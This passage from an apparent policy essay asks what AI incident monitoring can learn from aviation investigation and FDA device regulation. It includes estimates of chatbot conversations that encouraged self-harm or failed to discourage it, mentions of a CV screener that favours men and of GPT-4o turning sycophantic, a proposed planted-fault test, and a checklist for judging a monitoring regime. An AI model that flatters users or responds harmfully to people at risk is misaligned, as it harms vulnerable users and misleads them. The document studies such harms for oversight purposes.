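When an airliner crashes, international rules require an independent authority to investigate and publish a report. Stein and colleagues cite 2011 research that found transport safety boards had sharply reduced deaths across different modes of transport, but only in high-income countries. An investigation board probably can't achieve much if nobody has the money or authority to carry out its recommendations.

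The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the risk of death in aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while traffic grew by 5% a year. It credits incident monitoring with encouraging a culture of safety. But aircraft, training and air traffic control changed over the same years, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to monitoring.

Even this long-established system has gaps. Kolomiiets cites an industry paper that found published final reports for only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. Reporting of events less serious than accidents depends on people's willingness to speak up. Pilots in Greece told researchers that fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting. In the United States, voluntary reports tend to increase after accidents, so a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more alert.

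A plane crash investigator also has two advantages over an AI monitor: everybody knows that the crash happened, and there is wreckage to examine. When an AI CV screener wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may never learn of the error. Accident investigation is therefore a good model for events like the Hugging Face intrusion, but a poor one for errors that nobody notices.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

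For *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed research to see what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It concluded that foundation models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It wanted AI regulators to copy several FDA features, including the burden of proof on developers, wide access to information, and checks that continue after sale. In its hypothetical example of software that guides a robotic arm to draw blood, the FDA reviews a 1% sample of patient data every six months and interviews people at a randomly chosen clinic. Similar checks would suit the hospital note-taker well.

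The maker of a heart stent can agree with the FDA to measure how much the stent reduces major cardiac events. But a foundation model has no single purpose, so its developer and a regulator have no such measure to agree on.

It is also less clear how a foundation model might cause harm. The Institute argues that even software that dispenses many different drugs fits the FDA's system, because people broadly agree on what can go wrong and where. With a foundation model, the same harm can have several possible origins, as with the CV screener that favours men.

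The Institute proposes splitting the task between a regulator that first examines the model in an open-ended way and sector regulators that then approve its high-risk uses. The FDA already takes a similar approach to ready-made software in medical devices, requiring further approval if a maker puts the software to a critical use that the first approval didn't cover. The Institute's proposal is sensible, but there is no agreed standard for passing the open-ended examination. The Institute accepts this and suggests starting with lighter requirements that become stricter as regulators learn.

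The FDA lets some medical devices onto the market because they resemble an approved one. Over several generations, each similar to the last, devices have drifted away from the use the FDA originally approved. The EU Code's exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models could lead to the same drift. To prevent this, the AI Office should compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full assessment.

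### Evidence on monitoring foundation models

Nobody has yet shown that monitoring foundation models across sectors reduces harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that there are no validated methods for monitoring AI after release. Stein and colleagues left it to future research to determine which kinds of monitoring work. The case for pooling reports therefore rests on calculations like the earlier one with ten sectors and on experience in other fields.

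Mengesha and colleagues show how much the present system misses. They estimated how many conversations with Americans seeking support had involved a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. They combined OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how well its models respond with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
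| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that the problem had become six times as bad. Some of the 12 entries describe many cases at once, and Mengesha and colleagues put the total they cover at between about 10,000 and 110,000, which is still less than 3% of the estimate.

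The estimate could be far too high. OpenAI measured its models' responses in especially challenging conversations, and the models presumably respond better in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They concluded that use had grown while each conversation had become safer. Given rough allowances for error, their method gave that conclusion a 59% probability, and gave 32% to the data being too weak to tell. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 400,000 conversations.

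OpenAI quickly discovered that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, but single successes like this are weak evidence that a central body could find a rarer fault in other firms' products.

A regulator could use planted faults to test whether pooling reports helps organisations recognise faults sooner. It could take 40 hospitals and employers, have a random half pool their reports, and feed invented reports of the same fault to both halves. The difference in how quickly each half recognised the fault would be the first direct measurement of what pooling adds.

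### A checklist for judging a regime

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What share of all outputs does it cover, and whose are missing? | It counts member organisations instead of outputs |
| How long did its last five faults go undetected? | Nobody worked out when they began |
| What share of incidents does it find, and how does it know? | It has never searched a random sample for unreported ones |
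| What share of its alarms are real? | It has no false alarms, which suggests that it looks only at obvious cases |
| What changed after its last ten findings? | Only documents changed |
| When did somebody last plant a fault, and did the warning reach every affected sector? | The staff knew about the test in advance |
| Can outsiders repeat the analysis? | It publishes conclusions without the numbers behind them |
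| Has it ever published something its funders or the developer disliked? | Every report finds nothing significant |
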